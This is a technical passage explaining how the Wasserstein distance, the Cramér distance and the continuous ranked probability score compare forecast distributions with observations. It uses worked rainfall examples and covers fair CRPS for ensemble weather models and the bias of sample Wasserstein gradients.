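| Standard normal shifts by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.04 |
| Standard normal shifts by 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Standard normal shifts by 10 | 10 | 10 | 8.87 | 1.00 |

W2 treats the distant 1% as ten times worse than the uniform error of 1, and the Cramér distance treats it as a hundred times less serious. Which is right depends on the user's loss. For a loss function f with slope f′, the error in the expected loss is

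E f(Y) − E f(X) = ∫ f′(x) (F(x) − G(x)) dx.

Suppose we use the mean of f under one distribution to estimate its mean under the other. If the slope of f is between −1 and 1 everywhere, the error is at most W1. For any slope, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality shows that the error is at most the square root of ∫ f′(x)² dx times the square root of the Cramér distance. The error is also at most the total rise and fall of f times the largest gap between the distribution functions. *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* gives the general version, in which each l_p is the largest error over a class of functions with limited slopes.

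If a farmer loses $100 for each extra millimeter in the forecast with a 1% chance of an extra 100 mm, the expected loss is off by $100. W1 and the Cramér distance both give a bound of $100. The Cramér distance is small here, but its bound also grows with the length of the range over which the loss rises. If the loss instead rises by $100 over a single millimeter in the middle of that range and is flat elsewhere, the error is only $1. The bound is then $100 from W1, $10 from the Cramér distance and $1 from the largest gap.

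The effect of a shift on the Cramér distance depends on how wide the distributions are. For a small shift d of a standard normal distribution, the gap between the distribution functions is roughly proportional to d at every x, so the Cramér distance is about 0.28d². For a large shift, the distributions hardly overlap and E|X − Y| is nearly d. By the identity, the Cramér distance is then about d minus the Gini mean difference of a standard normal distribution, which is 2/√π or about 1.13. This explains the 8.87 in the table.

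*The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* proves that adding the same independent noise to two random variables never increases W1 or any l_p distance between them. The noise can, however, greatly reduce the Cramér distance. For example, point masses at 0 and 1 are 1 apart under both W1 and the Cramér distance. Adding standard normal noise to each leaves W1 at 1 but reduces the Cramér distance to 0.27.

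The Cramér distance also gives errors in spread less weight than the area does. Shifting a standard normal distribution by 0.80 or doubling its standard deviation produces an area of 0.80, but the Cramér distance is 0.18 for the shift and 0.09 for the doubling. Resin and colleagues prove that, for any two normal distributions, the share of the distance due to spread is never larger for the Cramér distance than for the area.

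Squaring therefore does not fix the engineers' complaint that a difference between the means hides the shape. In Eça and colleagues' example with a simulated mean of 2 instead of 1, the area was almost the same whether the simulated standard deviation was 0.5 or the correct 0.2. The Cramér distances are 0.62 and 0.77 respectively, so the simulation with the wrong spread is closer. Because its mean is wrong, its extra width puts more probability near the measurements. This may be a merit, since a simulation with a biased mean overstates its accuracy less when its distribution is wider, but the Cramér distance does not show whether the spread is right.

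### How far the measures can disagree

Let K be the largest gap. Since |F − G| is at most K everywhere, (F − G)² is at most K|F − G|, and integrating gives

Cramér distance ≤ K × W1.

The Cramér distance is at most K × W1, and K is at most 1, so the Cramér distance never exceeds W1. It equals K × W1 when the gap has the same height wherever it is not zero, as when a share q of a point mass moves by D. In the running example, the bound is 0.5 × 1.75 = 0.875 mm, and the actual distance is 0.5625 mm.

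An inequality in the other direction needs a limit on the range. Suppose both distributions lie in an interval of length L. The average gap over the interval is W1/L, and the average squared gap is the Cramér distance divided by L. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so

W1² ≤ L × Cramér distance.

The running example lies between 1 and 10 mm, so W1 ≤ √(9 × 0.5625) = 2.25 mm. Only the intervals where the CDFs differ contribute to W1, and their total length is 6 mm. Replacing 9 with 6 lowers the bound to 1.84 mm, close to the actual value of 1.75 mm.

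Without a limit on the range, W1 can stay large while the other measures go to zero. Gibbs and Su cite an example by Richard Dudley in which a distribution puts probability 1/n at n and the rest at 0. The largest gap between its distribution function and that of the point mass at 0 is 1/n, as is the Cramér distance, so both shrink as n grows, but W1 is always 1.

The largest gap between two distribution functions can also stay large while W1 and the Cramér distance shrink to zero. Pagès and Panloup (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance and discrepancies versus Wasserstein distances*, compare a point mass at 1/2 with a distribution that puts half its probability at 1/2 and half at 1/2 + 1/(2n). The largest gap is 1/2 for every n, while W1 is 1/(4n) and the Cramér distance is 1/(8n).

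A bounded density rules out this second kind of disagreement. Suppose G has a density of at most M, and F exceeds G by K at some point. To the right of that point F cannot fall and G can rise by at most M per unit, so the gap takes at least a length K/M to close. The area under it is at least that of a triangle, which gives

W1 ≥ K²/(2M).

If G exceeds F, the same argument works to the left. For example, if G is spread evenly between 0 and 10 mm, M is 0.1 per millimeter, and a forecast with W1 = 0.05 mm gives the probability of crossing any threshold to within 0.1. Pagès and Panloup prove bounds of this kind in any number of dimensions. They also bound W1 in terms of the largest gap when both distributions have a finite moment of order higher than 1. The constant in that bound depends on the moments, and in Dudley's example the second moment is n, so the bound does not imply that W1 shrinks.

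### Distributions without a mean

Under W1, every Cauchy forecast is infinitely far from a single observation. For the standard Cauchy distribution, the probability of exceeding a large x is about 1/(πx). The integral of 1/x out to infinity diverges, but the integral of 1/x² converges, so the Cramér distance is finite. For an observation at 0, it is

∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx = (2 ln 2)/π,

or about 0.44. For an observation at 10, it is 8.34. The Cramér distance can therefore distinguish a good Cauchy forecast from a bad one.

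The identity with expected distances cannot be used here, because E|X − Y| and E|X − X′| are both infinite, so their difference is undefined. A finite mean is sufficient but not necessary for a finite Cramér distance. If the probability of exceeding x falls like x^(−a), W1 from a point mass is finite when a > 1, and the Cramér distance is finite when a > 1/2.

Székely and Rizzo extend the energy distance to such cases by raising every distance to a power α between 0 and 2:

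2E|X − Y|^α − E|X − X′|^α − E|Y − Y′|^α.

When α is below 2, the expression is zero only if the distributions are equal. It requires a finite moment of order α instead of a finite mean, so any α below 1 works for the Cauchy distribution. At α = 2 it becomes 2(E X − E Y)², which is zero whenever the means are equal, even if the distributions differ.

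## The continuous ranked probability score

If one of the two distributions in the Cramér distance is a single observation, the result is the continuous ranked probability score. For a forecast F and an outcome y it is

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

where 1{x ≥ y} is 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. This is the CDF of the point mass δ_y. Lower scores are better, and only a forecast that puts all its probability on y scores zero.

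Suppose the forecast values are 1, 2, 6 and 10 mm and the observation is 5 mm. The gap between the two CDFs is 1/4 from 1 to 2, 1/2 from 2 to 6, and 1/4 from 6 to 10. Squaring each gap, multiplying by the length of its interval and adding the results gives a CRPS of 0.0625 + 1 + 0.25 = 1.3125 mm.

If a forecast is a single number x and the outcome is y, its CRPS is |x − y|, because the distribution functions of the forecast and the outcome differ by 1 everywhere between x and y. We can therefore compare the mean CRPS of an ensemble directly with the mean absolute error of a forecaster who gives only one number. A guide to the score that ECMWF published for hydrologists in December 2025 recommends thinking of it as the ensemble version of the absolute error.

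### Thresholds and quantiles

For each threshold t, the forecast gives a probability F(t) that the rainfall will be at most t. The squared difference between this probability and the outcome, (F(t) − 1{t ≥ y})², is the Brier score for this yes-or-no forecast. (The Brier score for several categories adds the squared errors over all answers, which would double this number.) The CRPS is the integral of these Brier scores over all thresholds. In the example, only thresholds between 1 and 10 mm contribute. Their average Brier score is 0.146, and multiplying by the 9 mm they cover gives 1.3125 mm.

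This integral counts all thresholds equally, but a weight w(x) inside it changes that, as it does for the Cramér distance. scoringrules' *Ensemble forecasts* describes a simple way to compute the weighted score by transforming all the values with a function whose slope is w and then taking the ordinary CRPS. For a farmer who only worries about rain between 8 and 20 mm, this means moving every value outside that range to its nearer edge. The forecast becomes 8, 8, 8 and 10, the observation becomes 8, and the score is 0.125 mm.

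We can also slice the score by probability level. Suppose a forecaster has to name the quantile q at level u, and pays u for each millimeter by which the outcome exceeds q and 1 − u for each millimeter by which it falls short. Raising q slightly saves u whenever the outcome is above q and costs 1 − u whenever it is below. For a continuous distribution the two balance when the outcome is below q with probability u, so the true quantile has the lowest expected penalty. This penalty is the quantile loss, also called the pinball loss, and

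CRPS(F, y) = 2 × the integral, over u from 0 to 1, of the quantile loss of F⁻¹(u).

To see why, note that at thresholds x to the left of y the squared gap is F(x)², which is the integral of 2u over the levels u from 0 to F(x). If we integrate over the thresholds first, each level u contributes 2u times the distance by which its quantile falls short of y. To the right of y the squared gap is (1 − F(x))², and by the same argument each level contributes 2(1 − u) times the distance by which its quantile exceeds y.

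This form also shows that the CRPS is proper. The true distribution has the right quantile at every level, so no other forecast can have a lower expected loss at any level.

### What the spread term does

The Wasserstein distance from the forecast to the observation is the integral of |F⁻¹(u) − y| over all levels u. Each millimeter of error counts the same at every level and in both directions, so the integrand is twice the quantile loss for the median. A forecaster scored this way does best by reporting the median for every quantile, and so claiming no uncertainty.

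The CRPS avoids this by subtracting a term for the forecast's spread. In the previous section we wrote the Cramér distance as E|X − Y| − ½E|X − X′| − ½E|Y − Y′|. If Y is always y, the last term is zero, and E|X − y| is W1(F, δ_y), so

CRPS(F, y) = W1(F, δ_y) − ½E|X − X′|.

In the example this is 3.25 − 1.9375 = 1.3125 mm.

Although the score subtracts the spread, a forecaster cannot lower it by making the forecast extremely wide. By the triangle inequality, |X − X′| is at most |X − y| + |X′ − y|, so half the expected spread never exceeds W1(F, δ_y). Moving every forecast value ten times as far from the observation multiplies both terms, and therefore the score, by ten.

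To see how the two terms balance, let the outcome be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the forecast normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Their difference has variance σ² + 1, so the expected W1 is √(2(σ² + 1)/π). The spread term is σ/√π.

| Forecast's standard deviation | Expected W1 to the outcome | Spread term | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
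| 1 | 1.13 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 1.78 | 1.13 | 0.66 |

The expected W1 rises with σ, while the expected CRPS is lowest at the correct value of 1. A forecast with no uncertainty (σ = 0) has a higher expected CRPS than one with twice the true standard deviation (σ = 2).

### One forecast and many observations

Now suppose we judge a single forecast F against k observations with the empirical CDF G. At a threshold t, a share G(t) of the observations is at most t, so the average of the squared errors is

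G(1 − F)² + (1 − G)F² = (F − G)² + G(1 − G).

The integral of (F − G)² is the Cramér distance, and the integral of G(1 − G) is half the Gini mean difference of the observations. Therefore

mean CRPS = Cramér distance to the empirical distribution + ½E|Y − Y′|,

where Y and Y′ are independent draws from the k observations. For observations of 3, 4, 5 and 8 mm, the example forecast scores 1.3125, 1.3125, 1.3125 and 2.3125 mm. The mean is 1.5625 mm, which is the Cramér distance of 0.5625 plus 1.

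The added term does not depend on the forecast, so the mean CRPS and the Cramér distance always rank forecasts in the same order. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues note this when discussing a study that ranked climate models by mean CRPS. They suggest that the Cramér distance may be preferable because it is zero for a perfect match. They also use the relationship between the two measures to prove that the Cramér distance is k-proper for every k.

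The identity is a case of a general rule for proper scores, in which the expected score is the unavoidable error plus the forecast's divergence from the true distribution. Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules*, use the first part to measure the aleatoric uncertainty of machine learning predictions and the second to measure the epistemic uncertainty. They have to approximate both because the true distribution is unknown.

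The Wasserstein distance can give a different order. The table compares three other forecasts with the original one, using the same four observations.

| Forecast (mm) | W1 to the record | Cramér distance | Mean CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5, 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| exactly 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1, 2, 6, 10 | 1.75 | 0.5625 | 1.5625 |
| 3, 4, 5, 16 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The forecast 1, 2, 6, 10 is better than 3, 4, 5, 16 by W1, but worse by the Cramér distance and the mean CRPS. The second forecast has one value that is 8 mm too high. This makes a long gap between the distribution functions that is only 1/4 high, and squaring shrinks it. W1 gives the right order for a farmer who loses $100 per millimeter of rain, since the expected loss is off by $25 with the first forecast and by $200 with the second. The second forecast is better for someone who needs the probability of more than 3 mm. Three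 quarters of the observations exceed 3 mm, and the second forecast gives this a probability of 3/4, while the first gives it 1/2.

The identity applies only when the same forecast is used for all the observations. The mean CRPS of such a forecast is at least half the Gini mean difference of the record, here 1 mm, but a forecaster who issues a new forecast every day can score below this bound. In the earlier example with a new μ each day, the expected CRPS is 0.56 for the ideal forecaster, 0.80 for the climatological forecaster, and 1.39 for the sign-biased forecaster.

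Some papers use "expected CRPS" to mean the Cramér distance. *Statistical Error Bounds for Generative Solvers of Chaotic PDEs* (Armegioiu, 2026), for example, uses it for a formula that subtracts ½E|Y − Y′|. The average of the CRPS over outcomes omits this term, so it is larger than the Cramér distance by half the Gini mean difference of the outcomes. Both quantities rank forecasts the same way, but their values are not comparable.

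### The CRPS is not a Wasserstein distance

Two forecasts that are close under W1 have similar scores whatever happens. For forecasts F and H, the difference of the two squares gives

CRPS(F, y) − CRPS(H, y) = ∫ (F − H)(F + H − 2 × 1{x ≥ y}) dx.

The second factor is always between −2 and 2, so the scores differ by at most 2 × W1(F, H). For the forecasts 1, 2, 6, 10 and 3, 4, 5, 16, W1 is 2.75 mm, so their scores differ by at most 5.5 mm for any outcome.

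The factor of 2 cannot be lowered. If a forecast of exactly 0 mm is changed by moving 1% of its probability to 1 mm, W1 between the old and new forecasts is 0.01 mm. If the outcome is 1 mm or more, the CRPS falls by 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199 mm, almost twice the W1 distance.

Armegioiu proves the bound with couplings and uses it for models that simulate turbulent flow. If the simulated distribution approaches the true one under W1, its CRPS approaches the best possible value. The CRPS can also approach that value without convergence under W1, as Dudley's example in the previous section shows. Armegioiu's lemma also bounds the Cramér distance by 2 × W1, which is looser than necessary because the Cramér distance never exceeds W1.

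Training a model on the CRPS or on quantile losses does not amount to minimizing a Wasserstein distance, although both measures have a formula in terms of quantiles. Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin (2026) make this point about Moirai-2.0 in *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*. This forecasting model predicts the quantiles at the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9 and trains on their average quantile loss. That average approximates the CRPS, up to a factor of 2, and not W1(F, δ_y), which lacks the spread term.

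A model that minimized the expected W1 to each outcome would learn to predict the median with no uncertainty. W1 to the true distribution is a more sensible target. A model that can reproduce the true distribution exactly would minimize both this distance and the expected CRPS by doing so. Real models cannot reproduce it exactly, and the two measures can rank imperfect forecasts differently, as they do in the table above.

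Nine levels also give only a rough approximation of the CRPS. For the example forecast and an observation of 5 mm, twice the average quantile loss over the nine levels is 1.56 mm, while the CRPS is 1.3125 mm. The nine levels leave out the outer tenths of the distribution, so the forecast there is not directly evaluated in training.

The ECMWF guide loosely describes the CRPS as the area between two CDFs, but the formula it gives squares the gap between them. In the example, the area without squaring is 3.25 mm.

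### Ensembles as samples

So far we have treated the ensemble as the forecast itself, but we can also treat its M members as random draws from the distribution F that the forecasting system would produce with unlimited runs. The ordinary CRPS of the ensemble then overestimates the CRPS of F on average. The excess, as given by scoringrules, is E|X − X′|/(2M), where X and X′ are independent draws from F.

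The excess comes from the spread term. An average over all M² pairs includes M pairs in which a member meets itself, at a distance of zero, so it understates the spread of F. The fair CRPS divides by the M(M − 1) pairs of different members instead:

fair CRPS = (1/M) Σ |x_i − y| − 1/(2M(M − 1)) Σ Σ |x_i − x_j|.

For the four forecast values and an observation of 5 mm, the spread term rises from 1.9375 to 2.583 mm, and the score falls from 1.3125 to 0.667 mm.

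If F is the true distribution, its expected CRPS is ½E|X − X′|, and an ensemble of M independent draws from F has an expected CRPS higher by exactly 1/M of that. The excess is 2% with 50 members, 50% with two, and 100% with a single run.

The fair score, which removes the excess, is better for comparing forecasting systems with different numbers of members. The scoringrules package uses the ordinary CRPS by default, because decision makers have only the members, not the distribution behind them. But the ordinary score assumes that the outcome cannot lie outside the ensemble, which few users believe.

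*Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (Lima, Koukoula and colleagues, 2026) uses it for this reason. The study refined coarse rainfall forecasts for two severe storms in Switzerland with a physics-based model and with a generative model, which needs less computation and so produced more members. The ordinary CRPS would have given the larger ensemble an advantage unrelated to the quality of the model. The physics-based model had the best probabilistic skill for the storm of June 2018, and the generative model did better for that of June 2021.

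We can see what the fair score leaves out by sorting the members and writing each score as a weighted sum of their distances from the observation.

| Member (mm) | Distance from 5 mm | Weight in W1 | Weight in CRPS | Weight in fair CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/4 | 3/16 | 1/6 |
| 6 | 1 | 1/4 | 3/16 | 1/6 |
| 10 | 5 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | | 3.25 | 1.3125 | 0.667 |

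When the observation lies inside the ensemble, the values of the lowest and highest members do not affect the fair CRPS. If the highest member were 100 mm instead of 10, the fair score would still be 0.667 mm, while the ordinary CRPS would rise to 6.94 mm. Over many forecasts, the fair score still penalizes a system that produces such values too often, because sometimes several members will be extreme at once or all of them will fall on the same side of the observation.

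### Training weather models on the score

This gap matters when the score is the training objective of a machine learning model. Running many members during training takes a lot of computation, so developers want to use as few as two. Training on the ordinary CRPS with two members gives the model too little spread. If the outcomes are normal with standard deviation 1 and the model draws M members from a normal distribution with the correct mean, the expected ordinary CRPS is lowest at a standard deviation of 0.38 for M = 2, 0.89 for M = 16 and 0.96 for M = 50. The expected fair CRPS is lowest at 1 for every M.

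The fair score of two members, however, is the distance from the observation to the interval between them, so it is zero whenever the observation falls inside. *FourCastNet 3* (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) describes the case in which one member equals the observation. The score is then zero no matter where the other member is, so it does not constrain that member.

*AIFS-CRPS* (2024), which describes a machine learning ensemble model from ECMWF, introduced the almost fair CRPS, a compromise equal to α times the fair score plus 1 − α times the ordinary one. *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (2025) uses it with α = 0.95 to train versions of the same model. If one of two members is exactly right, each millimeter of error in the other adds 0.0125 mm to this score, compared with zero under the fair score. In medium-range forecasts, the model in *AIFS-CRPS*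 outperformed ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for most variables and lead times.

Bonev and colleagues instead changed scores while training FourCastNet 3. They started with the ordinary CRPS and 16 members, because the fair score sometimes made early training unstable, then used the fair score with two members and later four. They report results using the fair score with 50 members. The model beat the physics-based ensemble and nearly matched GenCast, a leading machine learning model, while running about eight times faster.

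Neither version of the score measures whether the values within one member are consistent with each other. Bonev and colleagues point out that shuffling the members at random at each location leaves the average CRPS unchanged but makes every weather map incoherent. They therefore added a second loss term, which applies the CRPS to the large-scale and small-scale wave patterns that make up each map.

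The ECMWF guide shows the same problem over time, with an artificial ten-day forecast of river flow. Its 11 members agree on the total volume of water but not on the day of the peak. Replacing them with 11 series that each follow one quantile from day to day leaves every daily CRPS the same, but raises the CRPS for the total flow over the ten days from 127 to 438 m³/s. This happens because the new series imply large uncertainty about the volume.

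## What a finite number of observations does to the comparison

The observations 3, 4, 5 and 8 mm are a sample from the distribution that produced them. Four other days would have given different readings, so even a perfect forecast differs from the observations. We still want a measure to favor the perfect forecast on average. The Cramér distance does this for any number of observations, but the Wasserstein distance can favor an imperfect forecast on average.

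In this section, G is the distribution that produces the observations, and Ĝ is the empirical distribution of k independent observations from it.

### Proper divergences

Thorarinsdottir and colleagues call a divergence d k-proper if

E d(G, Ĝ) ≤ E d(F, Ĝ)

for every forecast F and every true distribution G, where the expectation runs over all samples of k observations that G can produce. A modeler who believes in G then cannot expect a better result from submitting anything else. They propose this as a precise version of Ferson and colleagues' wish for a measure that is "mathematically well behaved". A divergence is asymptotically proper if the inequality holds between the limits of the two sides as k grows.

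Every divergence that comes from a proper scoring rule S is k-proper for every k. Such a divergence has the form d(F, Ĝ) = S(F, Ĝ) − S(Ĝ, Ĝ). The first term is the average penalty of F over the k observations, so its expected value is S(F, G). The second term does not involve F. Therefore

E d(F, Ĝ) − E d(G, Ĝ) = S(F, G) − S(G, G) = d(F, G) ≥ 0.

On average, the true distribution G does better than F by exactly the divergence between them, however small the sample. The Cramér distance has this property because it is the score divergence of the CRPS. The proof assumes only that each observation has distribution G, so the result also holds for correlated observations, such as rainfall on consecutive days.

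A k-proper divergence can still be a poor choice. The squared difference between the means is k-proper even though it ignores everything else about the distributions. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is k-proper too, but it is infinite between a continuous forecast and a finite sample, so Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, suggest sorting the data into bins first.

Asymptotic propriety is a much weaker condition. Suppose that d(G, Ĝ) stays below some fixed bound and goes to zero as observations accumulate. The expected divergence of the true distribution then goes to zero, and no forecast can do better in the limit because a divergence is never negative. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues use this argument for W1. The fixed bound exists if G has a limited range, but not if G is normal, because a single observation can then be arbitrarily far away. Bobkov and Ledoux (2020) show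 in *One-Dimensional Empirical Measures, Order Statistics, and Kantorovich Transport Distances* that the expected W1 between G and Ĝ goes to zero whenever G has a finite mean, even if its range is unlimited. W1 is therefore asymptotically proper for all distributions with a finite mean.

### The median of the observed share

We can see why W1 is not k-proper by looking at one threshold x at a time. Let Ĝ(x) be the share of observations at or below x. The expected area is the integral over x of E|F(x) − Ĝ(x)|, and the expected Cramér distance is the integral of E(F(x) − Ĝ(x))². The expected absolute error is lowest when F(x) is the median of Ĝ(x), and the expected squared error is lowest when F(x) is its mean. The mean of Ĝ(x) is G(x), but the median usually differs from G(x).

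Suppose that G(x) is 0.3 and there is one observation. The observed share is 0 with probability 0.7 and 1 with probability 0.3, so its median is 0, and a forecast of 0% minimizes the expected absolute error. That error is 0.30, compared with 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for the correct forecast of 30%. The expected squared error is 0.30 for the forecast of 0% and 0.21 for the forecast of 30%. As the number of observations increases, the forecast that minimizes the expected absolute error changes irregularly.

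| Observations | Forecast with the lowest expected absolute error | Its expected error | Expected error of the honest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.300 | 0.420 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.290 | 0.294 |
| 3 | 33% | 0.195 | 0.206 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.170 | 0.185 |
| 10 | 30% | 0.112 | 0.112 |

With k observations, the observed share is always a multiple of 1/k, and so is its median. The honest forecast of 0.3 is best with ten observations only because it is a multiple of 1/10.

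The forecast with the lowest expected area equals the median of the observed share at each x. This median is at least i/k when, with probability at least 1/2, at least i observations are at or below x. At least i observations are at or below x exactly when the i-th smallest is, so the condition holds when x is at least the median of the i-th smallest observation. The best forecast therefore puts probability 1/k on the median of each of the k sorted observations. If G is continuous, G(x) is almost never a multiple of 1/k, so this forecast has a strictly lower expected area than the true distribution for every k.

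Thorarinsdottir and colleagues illustrate the failure with a true distribution that is uniform between 0 and 1. With one observation, a forecast of exactly 1/2 has an expected area of 1/4, compared with 1/3 for the true distribution. For larger k, they put probability 1/k on each of the values i/(k + 1), which are the means of the sorted observations. In their Monte Carlo experiments, this forecast had a lower expected area than the truth for k up to 25. Using the medians instead lowers the expected area slightly further. For two observations, the medians are 0.293 and 0.707, and the expected area is 0.195, compared with 0.198 for the means and 0.229 for the truth. The table also includes the Cramér distance for the forecast built from medians.

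| Observations | Expected W1, truth | Expected W1, medians | Expected Cramér distance, truth | Expected Cramér distance, medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.229 | 0.195 | 0.083 | 0.106 |
| 4 | 0.160 | 0.146 | 0.042 | 0.048 |

The forecasts in the W1 columns differ mainly in spread. The true standard deviation is 0.289, while the forecasts built from medians have standard deviations of 0, 0.207 and 0.254 for one, two and four observations. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues conclude that the area validation metric encourages simulations with too little spread. The median forecasts' advantage over the truth shrinks quickly with more data, from 25% of the truth's expected area with one observation to 15% with two, 8% with four, and between 1% and 2% with 25.

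Averaging over many comparisons does not help if each involves few observations. A weather service that issues a new forecast every day and averages W1 over a year has 365 comparisons with k = 1, so its forecasters still do best by claiming no uncertainty. In the climate study by Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, each of 154 grid boxes has 30 yearly temperature maxima. Averaging over the boxes reduces the noise, but k is still 30.

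Other popular measures can also favor a wrong forecast over the truth. With one observation and a true distribution that is uniform on [0, 1], the expected Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is 3/4 for the truth but only 1/2 for a forecast that gives probability 1/2 each to 0 and 1. This measure therefore favors too much spread, whereas W1 favors too little. In Monte Carlo experiments with 1, 2, 5, 6 and 10 observations, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues found that the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities, favored a forecast of 10% over the true probability of 25%.

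### How much distance sampling adds

Even a correct model has a positive area between its CDF and the data's. At each threshold, the observed share has mean G(x) and variance G(x)(1 − G(x))/k. For large k it is roughly normal, and the expected absolute deviation of a normal quantity from its mean is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Integrating over x gives

E W1(G, Ĝ) ≈ √(2/(πk)) × ∫ √(G(x)(1 − G(x))) dx.

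For a uniform distribution between 0 and 10 mm, the integral is 10π/8, or 3.93 mm. With four observations, the formula gives an average area of 1.57 mm for a correct forecast, close to the exact value of 1.60 mm. The area we found earlier between this uniform forecast and the observations 3, 4, 5 and 8 mm was 1.125 mm. This is below that average, so it gives no reason to doubt the forecast.

For a normal distribution, the formula gives an expected area of about 1.29 times the standard deviation divided by √k. The measured deflections of ASME's ten beams had a standard deviation of 0.568 mm, so an exactly correct model would have an expected area of about 0.2 mm. The reported area was 1.26 mm, so sampling explains only a small part of it.

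Bobkov and Ledoux prove that the expected area of a correct model is at most (1/√k) × ∫ √(G(1 − G)) dx, which is 1.96 mm for the uniform example. They also show that it cannot shrink faster than 1/√k unless G is a point mass, so halving it takes at least four times as many observations. It shrinks at that rate exactly when the integral is finite, which is true whenever G has a finite moment of some order above 2. With heavier tails, it can shrink more slowly. If the probability of exceeding x falls like x^(−1.5), the expected area shrinks like k^(−1/3), and halving it takes eight times as many observations. If the probability falls like x^(−1.25), halving the area takes 32 times as many. For some distributions with a finite mean, the expected area shrinks as slowly as we like.

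Distances of higher order can be more sensitive to sampling even when the range is limited. Suppose it rains either 0 or 10 mm, each with probability 1/2, and a correct forecast is compared with 100 observations. If the observed share of dry days differs from 1/2 by e, then W1 is 10e and W2 is 10√e. Their expected values are about 0.4 mm and 1.8 mm.

Sampling also adds to the Cramér distance, but in a simpler way. The expected squared error at x is (F(x) − G(x))² plus the variance of the observed share, so

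E Cramér(F, Ĝ) = Cramér(F, G) + (1/k) × ∫ G(x)(1 − G(x)) dx.

The last integral is half the Gini mean difference of G, which is finite whenever G has a finite mean. The formula is exact, and the added term is the same for every forecast F.

The amount that sampling adds to W1 depends on the forecast and is often largest for good forecasts. If a forecast is certain of 5 mm, its area is the average distance of the observations from 5 mm. The expected value of this average is the same for every k, so sampling adds no bias. A forecast whose whole range lies above every possible observation also has no bias, because its area is always the difference between the means. Sampling therefore shrinks the expected gap between a good and a bad forecast. If the truth is uniform between 0 and 10 mm, W1 from the truth is 0 for the correct forecast and 2.5 mm for the certain forecast of 5 mm. With four observations,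 the expected areas are 1.60 and 2.50 mm, so the difference falls from 2.5 to 0.9 mm. The expected Cramér distances are 0.42 and 1.25 mm, and their difference of 0.83 mm is exactly the Cramér distance between the two forecasts.

Because the added term does not depend on F, we can also estimate it from the data and subtract it. The estimate is half the average absolute difference between distinct pairs of observations, divided by k. For 3, 4, 5 and 8 mm, the average difference is 16/6 = 2.67 mm, so the estimate is 0.33 mm. Subtracting it lowers the Cramér distance from 0.56 to 0.23 mm for the forecast 1, 2, 6, 10 and from 0.18 to −0.15 mm for the uniform forecast. The true distance cannot be negative, but an estimate of it that is right on average must fall below zero for some samples. Subtracting the same amount from every forecast's distance does not change the ranking.

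### Training a model on samples

The bias affects machine learning. Stochastic gradient descent, a common way to train a model, repeatedly draws a small sample of data, computes the slope of the loss with respect to the model's parameters and takes a small step downhill. The method relies on the sample slopes being right on average. *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* proved in 2017 that they are not when the loss is a Wasserstein distance.

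The proof uses a model with a single parameter. It rains with probability 0.3, and the model gives rain the probability θ. The outcome y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. W1 between the model and the truth is |θ − 0.3|, so its slope in θ is −1 below 0.3 and +1 above it. If W1 is computed from a single day's observation, the slope is +1 on a dry day and −1 on a wet one. The average slope is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 for every θ, so training pushes θ down to 0. For the Cramér distance, the loss on a single day is (θ − y)², and the average slope is 2(θ − 0.3), which is zero at θ = 0.3.

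Larger samples reduce the problem but do not remove it. Suppose it rains with probability 0.95, and each step uses a sample of ten days. All ten days are wet with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the sample loss is lowest at θ = 1 more often than not, and training leads to a forecast of certain rain. In general, training leads to the median of the observed share, which is also the forecast that minimizes the expected area.

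The theorem also shows that for every sample size there are a true probability and a model probability for which the average sample slope is off by at least 0.27. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, the sample slope for W1 approaches the true slope as the sample grows. The two results are compatible because the convergence holds for a fixed model and a fixed true distribution, while the error occurs when the model probability is close to the true one, in a region that shrinks as the sample grows. If the true probability is 1/2 and the sample has 100 observations, the average sample slope is off by at least 1/6 for model probabilities θ from 0.5 to about 0.535.

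Among the integrals of |F − G|^p, only the one with p = 2 has a derivative with respect to F that stays unbiased when G is replaced by Ĝ, the empirical distribution function of a sample from G. The derivative of |F − Ĝ|^p with respect to F is proportional in size to |F − Ĝ|^(p−1). For p = 2 the derivative is 2(F − Ĝ), which is linear in Ĝ, so its average over samples is 2(F − G).

The paper tested the consequences in several experiments. In the simplest, the outcomes were 0, 1 and 10, and the model had to give 1 and 10 the same probability. When trained on the Wasserstein loss with one observation at a time, the model put most of the probability on 0. Its fit was worse, even by the true Wasserstein distance, than when it was trained on the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

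A second experiment trained a small neural network to predict a song's year from 90 features of the recording. The network gave a probability for each year from 1922 to 2011. Training on the Cramér distance gave the lowest root mean squared error and the lowest Wasserstein loss on the test data, while training on the Wasserstein loss itself did significantly worse. Training on the Kullback-Leibler divergence gave slightly better likelihoods. This experiment is good evidence for the theory because each song has its own features and only one year, so k is 1 however many songs there are. An image model that predicted the brightness of one pixel at a time gave a similar result.

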